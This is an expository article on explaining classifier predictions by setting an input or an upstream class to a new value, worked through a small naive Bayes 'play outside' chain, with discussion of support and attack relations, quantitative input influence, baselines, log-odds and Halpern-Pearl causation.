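# Setting an input or an upstream class to a new value to measure how a classifier's probabilities respond

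## Classifiers whose predictions feed other predictions

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Many classifiers compute a probability for each class before choosing one. An analyst can give one variable a new value, repeat the calculation and measure how much the probabilities change. The variable can be an input, or a class that the classifier predicted earlier and then used to predict something else. Several methods for explaining individual decisions use this kind of experiment.

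Albini, Rago and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation*, call the facts given to a classifier *feature variables* and the things it predicts *class variables*. An *input* is a full list of feature values. For each class variable, the classifier computes the probability of every possible value given the input and predicts the most probable one. A probability can therefore change a lot without changing the prediction. For example, if a class variable has two possible values, the classifier predicts the same value whether that value's probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

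The probability of a class given the input is its *posterior* probability. Its *prior* is the probability it had before anyone looked at the input. Bayes' theorem connects them. In the form that *Employing Bayesian Networks for the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Diseases* (2023) gives for medical classifiers, with C for a class (a disease, say) and E for the evidence,

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) / P(E).

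P(E) is the same for every class, so in practice one calculates P(C) × P(E | C) for each class and divides each result by their sum to make the probabilities add up to 1. P(E | C) is hard to estimate. Ten yes-or-no symptoms can combine in 1,024 ways, and few sets of patient records contain enough cases of each combination to work out roughly how often it occurs in each disease.

*Naive Bayes* gets round this with an assumption, namely that within any one class the features are independent of each other. P(E | C) then breaks up into a product, and Bielza and Larrañaga (2014), in *Discrete Bayesian Network Classifiers*, write the rule as

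P(c | x) ∝ P(c) × P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c) × … × P(xₙ | c),

where x₁ to xₙ are the feature values and ∝ means "is proportional to". The assumption is often false, of course: fever and sweating tend to go together even among people with the same illness. Bielza and Larrañaga note that the predicted classes may be good all the same, although the probabilities are not well calibrated, which means that a class with a computed probability of 0.9 need not turn out correct nine times in ten. Anyone who wants to measure how probabilities move should keep this in mind. A naive Bayes classifier can be right about which class is likelier and a long way off about how much likelier.

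Naive Bayes is the simplest *Bayesian network classifier*. These classifiers compute class probabilities from a directed graph of variables, in which the arrows never form a loop, and a table for each variable that lists its probabilities given the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values. In the naive Bayes graph, the only arrows run from the class to each feature, which is a little confusing at first because the classifier predicts the class from the features. More elaborate classifiers add arrows between features or into the class.

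### Classifier chains

A case often has several class variables to predict, and fitting a separate classifier for each one ignores any connection between them. *MLPTR-CC* (2026) describes a system that recommends pathology tests from a patient's symptoms. Doctors often order liver function tests and bilirubin tests together, which independent classifiers cannot capture, so the system arranges its classifiers in a sequence. Each one receives the symptoms and the outputs of all the classifiers before it.

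In a *classifier chain*, the outputs of some classifiers become inputs to others. Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, define the term to include any such structure without loops. A class variable whose predicted value is an input to another classifier is an *upstream class variable*. Read and colleagues also point out that a chain corresponds to a Bayesian network, with each classifier supplying the conditional probabilities at one node.

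An upstream prediction can help a later classifier even when it comes from features the later classifier could use directly, and so adds no information about the case. Read and colleagues illustrate this with the task of deciding whether exactly one of two switches is on. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, cannot get all four settings right from the switch values alone. It can if it also receives the answer to an easier question, whether at least one switch is on, because twice that answer minus the two switch values gives the result. With more powerful base classifiers, such as decision trees, much of the chain becomes redundant.

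In a classifier chain, an early mistake becomes a false input to everything after it, which is called error propagation. The ordinary chain is also greedy, meaning that it fixes one value at each step and never revises it. In a three-label example from Read and colleagues, the greedy chain ends at a combination with probability 0.268, although another combination has probability 0.288. A *probabilistic* classifier chain avoids this by keeping all the branches. *Coarse composition suffices* (2026) compares both kinds on the task of predicting which of five activities an antimicrobial peptide has. The probabilistic chain gets the probability that a peptide is antifungal by summing over every activity profile that includes "antifungal", while the ordinary chain follows a single trajectory. The drawback of keeping all the branches is that the number of profiles doubles with each additional yes-or-no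 label. A chain that follows a single trajectory can pass on either classes or probabilities. scikit-learn's *ClassifierChain*, a standard implementation, passes on predicted classes by default (hard passing) and offers probabilities as an option (soft passing).

Developers commonly train the later classifiers on the true upstream classes, which the training data contain, but in use the chain has only its own predictions. *SRCWDNet* (2026), a neural network that labels remote-sensing images, narrows this gap by feeding in the true label with probability 0.9 during training and the model's own prediction otherwise. The later classifier still learns to treat the upstream value as mostly correct, although in use that value is a prediction that may be wrong.

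### The "play outside" classifier

*Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Rago, Albini and colleagues, 2020) illustrates its explanation method on a small chain of two naive Bayes classifiers. The feature variables are wind and temperature, each low, medium or high, and pressure, which is low or high. The class variables are rain and playing outside, each yes or no. The first classifier predicts rain from temperature and pressure. The second predicts playing outside from wind, temperature and the predicted rain. The chain is a variant of the Bayesian chain classifier, which *Bayesian Chain Classifiers for Multidimensional Classification* (Zaragoza, Sucar and colleagues) introduced to combine classifier chains with Bayesian networks.

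Pressure therefore affects the final prediction only through rain, wind affects it directly, and temperature does both. *Relation-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers*, by the same researchers, uses a different "play outside" classifier, with humidity as a fourth input and only two values per variable. Results for that classifier do not apply to this one.

The chain needs these probabilities:

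| Variable and value | Prior | Given rain | Given no rain | Given play | Given no play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind low | 0.33 | – | – | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Wind medium | 0.33 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Wind high | 0.33 | – | – | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Temperature low | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Temperature medium | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Temperature high | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
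| Pressure low | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Pressure high | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.98 | – | – |
| Rain yes | 0.67 | – | – | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Rain no | 0.33 | – | – | 0.98 | 0.15 |
| Play yes | 0.22 | – | – | – | – |
| Play no | 0.78 | – | – | – | – |

Rago and colleagues estimated these numbers from a list of the 18 possible inputs, each with its two classes. It rains in 12 of the 18 and playing outside is "yes" in 4, so the priors are 0.67 and 0.22. The entries of 0.02 stand for combinations that never occur in the list. None of the six dry cases has a high temperature, so plain counting would set the probability of a high temperature in dry weather to zero, and the whole product would be zero whatever the other factors were. Adding a small amount to each count, here 0.1, prevents this. Bielza and Larrañaga give the general form of the rule. With six dry cases and three possible temperatures,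 the estimate is (0 + 0.1) / (6 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.016, or 0.02 after rounding.

Now take a day with low wind, medium temperature and high pressure. This is the base case, against which one can measure any change. Rain comes first:

- rain yes: 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0419
- rain no: 0.33 × 0.49 × 0.98 = 0.1585

Dividing 0.1585 by the sum of the two products gives a probability of 0.79 for "no". The prior favoured rain by two to one, but high pressure is about four times as common on dry days as on wet ones, and medium temperature about twice as common. The chain passes "no rain" to the next classifier, which multiplies the prior for playing outside by the entries for low wind, medium temperature and no rain:

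- play yes: 0.22 × 0.48 × 0.72 × 0.98 = 0.0745
- play no: 0.78 × 0.28 × 0.22 × 0.15 = 0.0072

The probability of "yes" is 0.0745 / (0.0745 + 0.0072) = 0.91. This calculation doesn't use the 0.79 probability of a dry day. The chain treats the absence of rain as certain, so the result would still be 0.91 if that probability had been 0.51. Temperature counts twice, once directly and once through the rain prediction, although the naive Bayes rule treats the two as independent evidence.

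The posterior probabilities printed in the paper do not follow from its own table. Wind is not used to predict rain, yet for medium temperature and low pressure the paper lists the probability of rain as 0.94 when the wind is low and 0.79 when it is medium. The table gives 0.97 in both cases. For the base case, the paper lists 0.99 for each prediction, while the table gives 0.79 and 0.91. The predicted classes agree for all 18 inputs, so only the probabilities are wrong. Because measuring a response depends on those probabilities, every probability quoted for this classifier from here on comes from the table.

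### Setting a variable

In their 2023 paper, Albini and colleagues define an operation they write as "set". It has two cases. Let x be the input, V the variable the analyst wants to set, a its new value, and T = t the outcome of interest. Then P(T = t | x, set(V = a)) equals

- P(T = t | x′) if V is a feature variable, where x′ is the input x with the value of V replaced by a and every other feature left as it was;
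- P(T = t | x, V = a) if V is a class variable.

So a new feature value replaces the old one, whereas a class value is added to the conditions for the probability. In the example, the base case already contains "pressure high", and the pressure can't be both high and low, so "pressure low" must replace it. Rain has no value in the input, only a prediction that the chain derives from the input, so there is nothing to replace.

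Setting pressure to low changes the base case to low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, and the whole chain runs again, including the classifier for rain. Setting rain to "yes" leaves the input unchanged, so the classifier for playing outside receives "yes" for rain even though temperature and pressure keep the values that made a dry day likely. In this small chain, that only replaces one upstream value with another, but in a general Bayesian network, conditioning on a class can also change the probabilities of other class variables.

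The published version of the running-example paper, *Influence-Driven Explanations for Bayesian Network Classifiers* by Albini, Rago and colleagues, has a single definition instead. It defines a "modified input", which assigns the chosen value to the chosen variable, whether a feature or a class, and keeps all existing assignments. This wording is simpler, but it relies on inputs that can assign values to class variables too, so the distinction between the two cases is now made in the definition of an input.

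Setting an input such as pressure, or an upstream class such as rain, changes only the classifier's calculation. Setting pressure to low does not predict the effects of an actual fall in pressure, which might come with more wind. Albini and colleagues write in the published version that the influences in their explanations represent causal behaviour in the classifier "rather than in the world". Rago and colleagues add that any bias in the data, or imprecision in building the model, will also show up in those influences. In a chain for pathology tests, setting "bilirubin test recommended" to "no" shows how the later recommendations depend on that one, but not whether the patient needs the test.

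### Measuring a response and searching for a flip

"What if this value had been different?" also describes counterfactual explanations, which are better known and easily confused with measuring a response. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by describing a closest possible world in which the decision comes out differently, ideally one that changes the values as little as possible. *ACE* (2025) treats this as the optimisation problem of finding the input closest to the original at which the predicted class flips. The analyst chooses the outcome and searches for an input, whereas to measure a response the analyst sets a variable to a chosen value and observes the resulting probability.

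Changing the wind from low to medium in the base case lowers the probability of playing outside from 0.91 to 0.81. The prediction is still "yes", so a search for changes that flip it would miss this response. If distance is the number of features changed, the search finds two inputs at distance one, since either low pressure or high temperature is enough to produce a "no". *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a distance of this type and so obtains explanations that are disjunctions: the decision would have changed if the pressure had been low or the temperature high. If the distance gave more weight to a change in pressure than to a change in temperature, only high temperature would remain.

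Unlike a measured response, a counterfactual explanation guarantees a changed prediction. This guarantee does not depend on a distance function, since *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* also introduces a restricted class of counterfactual explanations that keeps it without one. A feature passes the weakest of Albini and colleagues' tests if changing its value could alter the probability of the predicted class at all. They call this test too weak to define counterfactual explanations, because a change in probability may leave the classification unchanged. Wind passes the test in the base case, but changing wind alone would not change the prediction to staying indoors.

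## Changing one input and measuring the response

To measure how a classifier responds to one of its inputs, an analyst copies the list of feature values, replaces one value in the copy, runs the classifier on it and compares the new probabilities with the old ones. The analyst does not retrain the classifier, so both results come from the same one. In a chain of classifiers, the analyst has to start the second run from the first classifier and recompute every later prediction. The *total response* is the resulting change in an output probability.

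In the base case (low wind, medium temperature, high pressure), the chain gives a probability of 0.21 for rain and 0.91 for playing outside. Setting the pressure to low changes one factor in each of the products for rain:

- rain yes: 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1256
- rain no: 0.33 × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0032

The probability of rain rises from 0.21 to 0.97, so the chain now passes "rain" to the second classifier:

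- play yes: 0.22 × 0.48 × 0.72 × 0.02 = 0.0015
- play no: 0.78 × 0.28 × 0.22 × 0.85 = 0.0408

The probability of playing outside falls from 0.91 to 0.04. Pressure is not an input to the second classifier, so an analyst who reran only that classifier would have measured no response.

The analyst must also compare the probability of the same class in both runs. The highest probability is 0.91 for playing outside before the change and 0.96 for staying in after it. Comparing those two figures would make a reversed prediction look like a slight gain in certainty. Some systems make this mistake easy. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) audited seven language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their "confidence" score is a fixed rescaling of the highest probability, whichever answer that belongs to.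 On some of these models, adding a second question to a request also changed the answer to the first, so everything in the request except the value under test has to stay the same.

### Choosing the replacement value

Pressure has two values in this classifier, so only one replacement is possible. Temperature has three, and the two possible replacements give very different results. In the base case, the temperature is medium and the probability of no rain is 0.79. Changing the temperature to low leaves the probability at 0.79, because the rain classifier's table has the same entries for low and medium temperature. Changing it to high lowers the probability to 0.07. Whether the rain prediction responds to temperature therefore depends on which temperatures are compared.

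An analyst can pick one contrast, try every alternative, average over the alternatives, or draw a replacement at random:

| Replacement for medium temperature | Probability of no rain | Fall from 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.79 | 0 |
| High | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| Average over low and high | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Average over random draws from all three values | 0.55 | 0.24 |

A single contrast is right for someone who already has a comparison in mind, such as yesterday's weather or an applicant who got the loan. Trying every alternative gives the most information, but as a list of numbers rather than one. Each of the two averages gives one number but hides the pattern, which here is that only high temperatures make any difference.

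### Support and attack

Rago and colleagues use these comparisons to label a variable's present value. The value *supports* a prediction if other values would make the prediction less probable, and *attacks* it if they would make it more probable. When a variable has three or more possible values, some alternatives can raise the probability while others lower it, so Rago and colleagues define a strict rule (monotonic) and a looser one (stochastic).

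Let V be the variable under test, v its present value, and t the predicted value of a class variable T that V influences directly. Write f(a) for the probability of T = t when V is set to a and the other direct influences on T keep their present values. Then v is

- a monotonic support if f(v) > f(a) for every other value a;
- a monotonic attack if f(v) < f(a) for every other value a;
- a stochastic support if f(v) > Σ P(a) f(a) / Σ P(a), where both sums run over the values other than v;
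- a stochastic attack if f(v) is less than that same average.

The weights P(a) are the prior probabilities of the alternatives. Dividing by their sum makes them add up to 1 when the present value is left out.

High pressure is a monotonic support for "no rain" in the base case, because the only alternative lowers the probability from 0.79 to 0.03. Low wind is a monotonic support for playing outside, because medium and high wind both lower the probability from 0.91 to 0.81. Medium and low temperature both give "no rain" a probability of 0.79. Under the strict rule, a value is a support only if every alternative lowers the probability, so temperature has no relation to the prediction. Under the looser rule, which uses the average over the alternatives, medium temperature is a support because that average is only 0.43.

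The labels are relative to the classifier's prediction, so they can swap when the prediction changes. With the pressure set to low, the chain predicts staying in with a probability of 0.964. Medium or high wind would raise that probability to 0.985, so low wind now attacks the prediction. Low wind favours playing outside in both cases, and its label changes only because the prediction does.

If every variable has two values, the two rules always agree, because there is only one alternative to average over. With more values, the strict rule often labels far fewer influences, which leaves a very short explanation. Rago and colleagues counted the labelled influences in several classifiers. In a classifier of German loan applicants, every influence was a support or an attack under the looser rule, but only 52% were under the strict one. In a chain that predicts six emotions from 72 features,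 the figures were 81% and 16%.

When values are nearly tied, a small change can also alter the strict rule's result. Low and medium temperature have the same entries because they occur equally often in the small list of cases behind the table. If a few extra records lowered the figure for low temperature from 0.79 to 0.78, medium temperature would become a monotonic support, although the classifier would have barely changed.

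The looser rule has a different weakness. On a day with low wind, low temperature, high pressure and a rain prediction of "no", the probability of playing outside is 0.70. If the rain prediction is held at "no", the probability would be 0.91 at medium temperature and 0.13 at high temperature. These average 0.52, which is below 0.70, so low temperature counts as a stochastic support for playing outside, even though medium temperature would make it more likely. A user who takes "support" to mean that any other value would lower the probability will draw the wrong conclusion. Rago and colleagues acknowledge formally that their looser rule does not satisfy the monotonicity principle, which the strict rule satisfies by design.

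Neither rule accounts for the size of the difference, so a present value that exceeds the average by 0.001 gets the same label as one that exceeds it by 0.5. Rago and colleagues suggest the difference between the two sides of the looser rule as a possible importance score, but leave this to future work. For medium temperature, the score would be 0.36.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Random replacement has a longer history. In 2016, Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, used it to find out which facts about a person an automated decision relied on. Their measure is

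ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

Here X is the original input, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same input with feature i replaced by Uᵢ, a value drawn at random from that feature's values in the data, independently of the other features. Q is the *quantity of interest*, which can be the outcome for one person, the acceptance rate of a group, or the difference between two groups.

For example, a moving company might use a classifier to screen job applicants, and the classifier might accept 20% of the women. An analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random one, and the acceptance rate does not change. Replacing their recorded ability to lift weights raises it. The classifier is therefore using lifting ability and not gender. A simple correlation could not show this because the two are correlated in the data.

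An experiment on real data supports this. Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether young people had ever been arrested, with and without gender as an input. For logistic regression, removing gender barely changed the correlation between gender and the predictions, which went from 0.265 to 0.253, but the influence measure fell from 0.135 to exactly 0. This is the best argument for changing inputs, instead of looking for patterns in past decisions, to find out what a classifier uses. However, a classifier with no gender input can still treat men and women differently through other features.

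For a single person, the 2016 measure uses the predicted class, not its probability. A feature's influence on the decision that the person received is the probability that replacing the feature's value with a random one changes that decision. In the base case, a random pressure is low half the time, which changes the prediction to staying in, so the influence of pressure is 1/2. The influence of temperature is 1/3, since only a high temperature changes the prediction. The influence of wind is 0, although setting the wind to medium lowers the probability of playing outside by 0.10. Missing such changes in probability is a real drawback. In income data, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of 19,537 people, no single feature had any influence on the outcome, so they then changed sets of features together.

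Later researchers kept the random draw and varied what they measured. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) applied the formula to predicted film ratings and averaged the difference in the model's numerical output, which also captures changes too small to alter a decision. *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) measured the share of cases across a whole population in which a random replacement changes the predicted class. It also pointed out that permutation importance, an older measure that shuffles one feature across the dataset and records the loss of accuracy, belongs to the same family. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (2017) noted that all of these methods require the analyst to be able to run the classifier on inputs that never occurred in the data.

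With probabilities as the output, the random draw is closely related to the looser rule of Rago and colleagues. A random draw sometimes returns the present value, which produces no change, whereas their average leaves the present value out. If the present value has prior probability p, then

f(v) − (average over random draws) = (1 − p) × (f(v) − average over the alternatives).

For medium temperature, p is 1/3, and 2/3 × 0.36 = 0.24, as in the table above. The two quantities always have the same sign, so a stochastic support is a value with a positive random-draw influence. The ratio of their sizes varies, however. A very common value will have a small random-draw influence even if every alternative would greatly lower the predicted probability. Features can therefore rank differently under the two measures.

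Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses the random-draw version alongside a second measurement. The first replaces the feature's present value with a random one in the case at hand and measures the change. The second puts the present value into randomly chosen other cases and measures its effect there. For medium temperature and "no rain", the first gives 0.24 and the second 0.12. Oh describes the temperature effect as "amplified" by its context. The two results differ because on a low-pressure day, rain is almost certain whatever the temperature.

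### What the comparison does to the answer

Researchers wrote a lot about replacement values in 2025 and 2026, mostly for methods that replace many features and divide the total change among them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices: all zeros, the average case, a sample from the training data, or a specially made input, such as a blurred copy of an image. They argue that a result can be interpreted only relative to the replacement chosen, and propose a checklist for reporting such choices. A variable whose values are low, medium and high has no zero or average, so anyone explaining a classifier like the "play outside" chain has to name actual values.

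In a simulation in Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, the main reason for a rejected applicant's low score depends on which other applicants are used for comparison, even though the applicant and the model stay the same. The applicant has a recent serious delinquency and is using 53% of the available credit. The delinquency is the main reason when the comparison is with a broad sample of applicants who only just passed, but credit use is the main reason when the comparison is with passing applicants who have more similar delinquency histories and use 27% of their credit on average. The choice of comparison also matters legally, because American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them of their right to ask for them. As Sudjianto and Burakov describe it, the official guidance on Regulation B includes,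 among the ways of choosing those reasons, comparing the applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score and with all applicants. Two lenders could therefore follow the guidance and give the same person different reasons.

The choice of reference also affects explanations outside finance. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies one explanation method to a neural network's predictions using two different reference states, and the results differ visibly in which variables matter. It treats both results as correct answers to different questions, but warns that a variable may appear important just because it lies furthest from the reference. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) finds a related problem in how researchers rank explanation methods. They often remove the supposedly important features and measure how far the prediction falls, but the ranking depends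 heavily on the replacement values.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of replacing absent features to see which helps people most. The study gave the resulting explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, and collected 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight reliably made decisions more accurate. Three of them, including replacement by the average case, raised the odds of higher reported confidence by about half or a little more. People found the explanations clearest when each missing feature was drawn separately from the data, and most confusing when missing features were set to zero. The explanations were Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of other replacements, so the result does not carry over directly to a single measured response. Still, it does not support the idea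 that one replacement value is best, and it gives some reason to worry about explanations that raise people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

It is sensible to report the replacement along with the response. "Changing the temperature from medium to high lowers the probability of no rain from 0.79 to 0.07" is a complete statement, whereas "Temperature has an importance of 0.24" omits the change that was made. When a feature has only a few values, the analyst can easily list the response to each, which shows the tie between low and medium temperature that any average hides. Random draws are most useful for continuous features such as income, whose values cannot all be listed. The analyst must then also decide whether to draw from all cases or only from similar ones, since a value from a very different case may produce a combination that never occurs.

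### Probability or log-odds

The size of a response depends on the scale used to measure it as well as on the replacement value. The same change in evidence moves a probability less when it is near 0 or 1, so many researchers measure responses in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the scale has no upper or lower limit. A shift of −2 lowers a probability of 0.50 to 0.12, but it lowers 0.99 only to 0.93. The first response looks much larger than the second when measured in probability, although the evidence against the prediction is equally strong in both cases.

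Naive Bayes shows why this scale is natural. Dividing the product for "no rain" by the product for "rain" gives the odds, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each feature then contributes its own term, the logarithm of P(value | no rain) / P(value | rain). This term is the feature's *weight of evidence*. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) gives the equivalent definition as the change in log-odds that comes from learning the value. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) offers a plain reading: a weight of log 2 means that the evidence doubles the odds. (That is 0.69 with natural logarithms and 0.30 with base ten, and both are in use.)

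High pressure has a weight of ln(0.98/0.25) = 1.37 in favour of "no rain", and low pressure has a weight of ln(0.02/0.75) = −3.62. Changing the pressure from high to low therefore shifts the log-odds of "no rain" by −3.62 − 1.37 = −4.99, whatever the temperature. The weight of 1.37 compares knowing that the pressure is high with not knowing the pressure, so it is not the response to changing the pressure from one value to another.

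Because the terms add, changing one input shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever fixed values the other inputs have. Changing the wind from low to medium always lowers the log-odds of playing outside by 0.86, which takes the probability from 0.91 to 0.81 in the base case and from 0.04 to 0.02 with low pressure. The amplified temperature effect also disappears on this scale, because Oh's two measurements are equal for any output to which the feature contributes a separate term. High pressure allows the temperature to change the probability more, but it doesn't change how much the temperature shifts the log-odds.

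Log-odds are not always the better measure, because people act on probabilities, and an equal shift in log-odds can have unequal consequences. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) gives the example of Alice, with a predicted risk of 0.10, and Bob, with 0.25. The same change in a feature multiplies each person's odds by five, raising Alice's risk to 0.36 and Bob's to 0.63. If a decision depends on whether the risk exceeds one half, the outcome changes only for Bob.

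Log-odds also magnify the least reliable numbers in a classifier. The entry of 0.02 for low pressure on dry days comes entirely from the 0.1 that Rago and colleagues added to each count. If they had added 0.01, the entry would have been about ten times smaller. The probability of rain after setting the pressure to low would have risen only slightly, from 0.97 to nearly 1, but the response in log-odds would have grown by about 2.3. Much of the −4.99 therefore comes from the choice of how much to add to each count.

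The direct evidence is also mixed. Delaunay considers two redundant cues, either of which is enough for the prediction. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so both cues seem unimportant on the probability scale. To test whether log-odds help, Delaunay planted known decision rules and ran the same explanation method on both scales. With log-odds, the method was better at recovering "A or B" rules when the probabilities were close to 1, but worse at recovering "A and B" rules. Log-odds gave no consistent gain on ordinary text. Since users seldom know in advance which kind of rule a model has learned, it is safest to report the probabilities before and after the change, which readers can use to calculate the log-odds.

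Averaging log-odds can give a different result from averaging probabilities and then taking the log-odds. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4. The average of the log-odds is 2, but the log-odds of the average probability are 1.05. This difference can reverse a label. Suppose a present value gives a prediction a probability of 0.60, and two equally likely alternatives give it 0.99 and 0.15. The alternatives average 0.57, so the present value is a stochastic support. In log-odds, the present value gives 0.41 and the alternatives average 1.43, so the present value would be an attack. The strict rule avoids this problem because a higher probability always means higher log-odds.

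### The cost in predictions

Measuring single changes is cheap. One prediction covers the original input, and each alternative value needs one more, so the total is

1 + Σ (number of values of V − 1),

where the sum runs over the variables under test. For the three inputs of the "play outside" chain, that makes 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6 predictions. With ten inputs of three values each it would be 21, whereas running every possible combination would take 59,049.

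Rago and colleagues give this formula for their support and attack rules, with upstream classes included among the variables. For *Child*, a network of 20 variables for diagnosing illness in newborn babies, the formula gives fewer than 60 predictions. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model to a classifier's answers on randomly altered inputs, uses 5,000 by default. At 40 milliseconds per prediction, the slowest speed in their experiments, their method would take less than two and a half seconds and LIME more than three minutes. Their explanations are also the same every time, which sampling does not guarantee.

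The saving depends on having few values per variable. For text, where the usual change is to delete a word, Delaunay counts one prediction per word plus one for the original. For continuous features, the analyst has to sample. Datta and colleagues used 37,000 samples so that the chance of an error larger than 0.01 was under 5%, though a tighter bound earlier in the paper needs only about 18,400. Computing the average influence of the inputs took them less than a second for logistic regression and over five minutes for a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that is much slower to run. A classifier like the "play outside" chain needs no sampling, because weighting each value by its prior gives the exact average.

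## When no single change alters the decision

On a day with low wind, high temperature and low pressure, the "play outside" chain predicts rain and staying in. If the pressure were high, the chain would still predict rain because of the temperature, so the second classifier would receive the same values and the probability of playing outside would stay at 0.0005. If the temperature were medium, the chain would still predict rain because of the low pressure, and the probability of playing outside would rise only to 0.04. Changing both gives the base case, where the probability is 0.91.

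Low pressure and high temperature are each enough to keep people indoors, so when both are present, changing only one doesn't alter the decision. An analyst who changes one input at a time may therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that experiments on the inner parts of neural networks also systematically miss causes that act at the same time and have similar effects.

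### The "but for" test

In law, the usual test of causation is whether the outcome would have occurred "but for" the supposed cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives an example where this test fails. An arsonist drops a match in a dry forest and lightning strikes a tree, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing only one of them would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test.

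Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's remedy is to apply the test while holding other variables at chosen values. If the match is held at "not dropped", the fire depends on the lightning. Their definition has three conditions for one or more values to be an *actual cause* of an outcome:

- the values and the outcome both occurred;
- with some other variables held at suitable values, changing the supposed cause would have prevented the outcome;
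- no smaller part of the supposed cause meets the first two conditions.

The difficulty is in defining "suitable". The original 2001 definition let the analyst hold variables at values they did not actually have, which allowed too many things to count as causes. Suppose a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B does not shoot, and C does. If B is held at "shoots" and C at "does not shoot", the prisoner's death depends on A, so A's loading the gun counts as a cause even though it played no part in the death. The 2005 version excludes this case by requiring the outcome to persist even when the analyst imposes only some of the chosen values. If only C is changed, the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun does not count as a cause.

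The 2015 version is simpler and stricter, because it allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. Under this version, the match and the lightning are together the cause, and each alone is only part of it. Likewise, low pressure and high temperature are together the cause of staying in. Liu, Shao and Liao (2026), in *Beyond But-for Test*, apply this version to networks of arguments that attack and defend one another. When two arguments each protect a third, neither passes the "but for" test, but the pair is a cause of the third argument's acceptance. Halpern says that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful, and he does not claim to have proved any version correct.

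Holding variables at their actual values can also separate two inputs that look interchangeable. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else. A woman with bad credit applies. As a man she would have failed the credit check, and with good credit she would still have been rejected for being a woman, so neither change alone gets her the loan. The bank lends only to men with good credit, so gender and credit play the same role if we look only at inputs and decisions. But the bank never checked her credit, so she did not fail a check. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a check, changing her gender gets her the loan and changing her credit does not, so her gender is the cause.

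This solution needs an intermediate variable. Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, point out that many disputes about causation don't arise for a classifier with only inputs and an output, because it has no intermediate variables. These disputes can arise for a classifier chain, where an upstream class such as rain is an intermediate variable.

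### Critical and potential influence

In their 2020 paper on counterfactual explanations, Albini and colleagues define two relations that deal with redundancy without using probabilities. Let V be a variable that directly influences a class variable T. In the present case V has the value v and the classifier predicts T = t. The influence of V on T is

- *critical* if every change in the value of V, with the other direct influences on T unchanged, changes the prediction for T;
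- *potential* if it is not critical, but the other direct influences have some possible combination of values for which V = v gives T = t and another value of V gives a different prediction.

An influence is critical if it passes a strict "but for" test, meaning that changing it to any other value would change the prediction. For a potential influence, the other variables can take values other than their actual ones, as in the original Halpern-Pearl definition. Both relations depend only on the predicted class, while support and attack depend on its probability.

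Albini and colleagues illustrate them with a university admissions classifier from Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*. It is a naive Bayes classifier with four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and met the expected grade average. It admits anyone whose probability of admission is at least 0.5. These are six of the sixteen possible applicants:

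| Qualifications the applicant has | Probability of admission | Critical influences | Potential influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | None | All four |
| Work experience | 0.0354 | Grade average | First application, exam |
| Grade average | 0.0426 | Work experience | First application, exam |
| Work experience, grade average | 0.9057 | Work experience, grade average | None |
| Work experience, grade average, first application | 0.9890 | Work experience, grade average | First application |
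| All four | 0.9971 | None | All four |

The applicant with no qualifications has no critical influence, since no single improvement would lead to admission. Once the applicant has work experience, the grade average becomes critical, and meeting the required average raises the probability of admission from 0.0354 to 0.9057. The applicant with all four qualifications can lose any one of them without being rejected.

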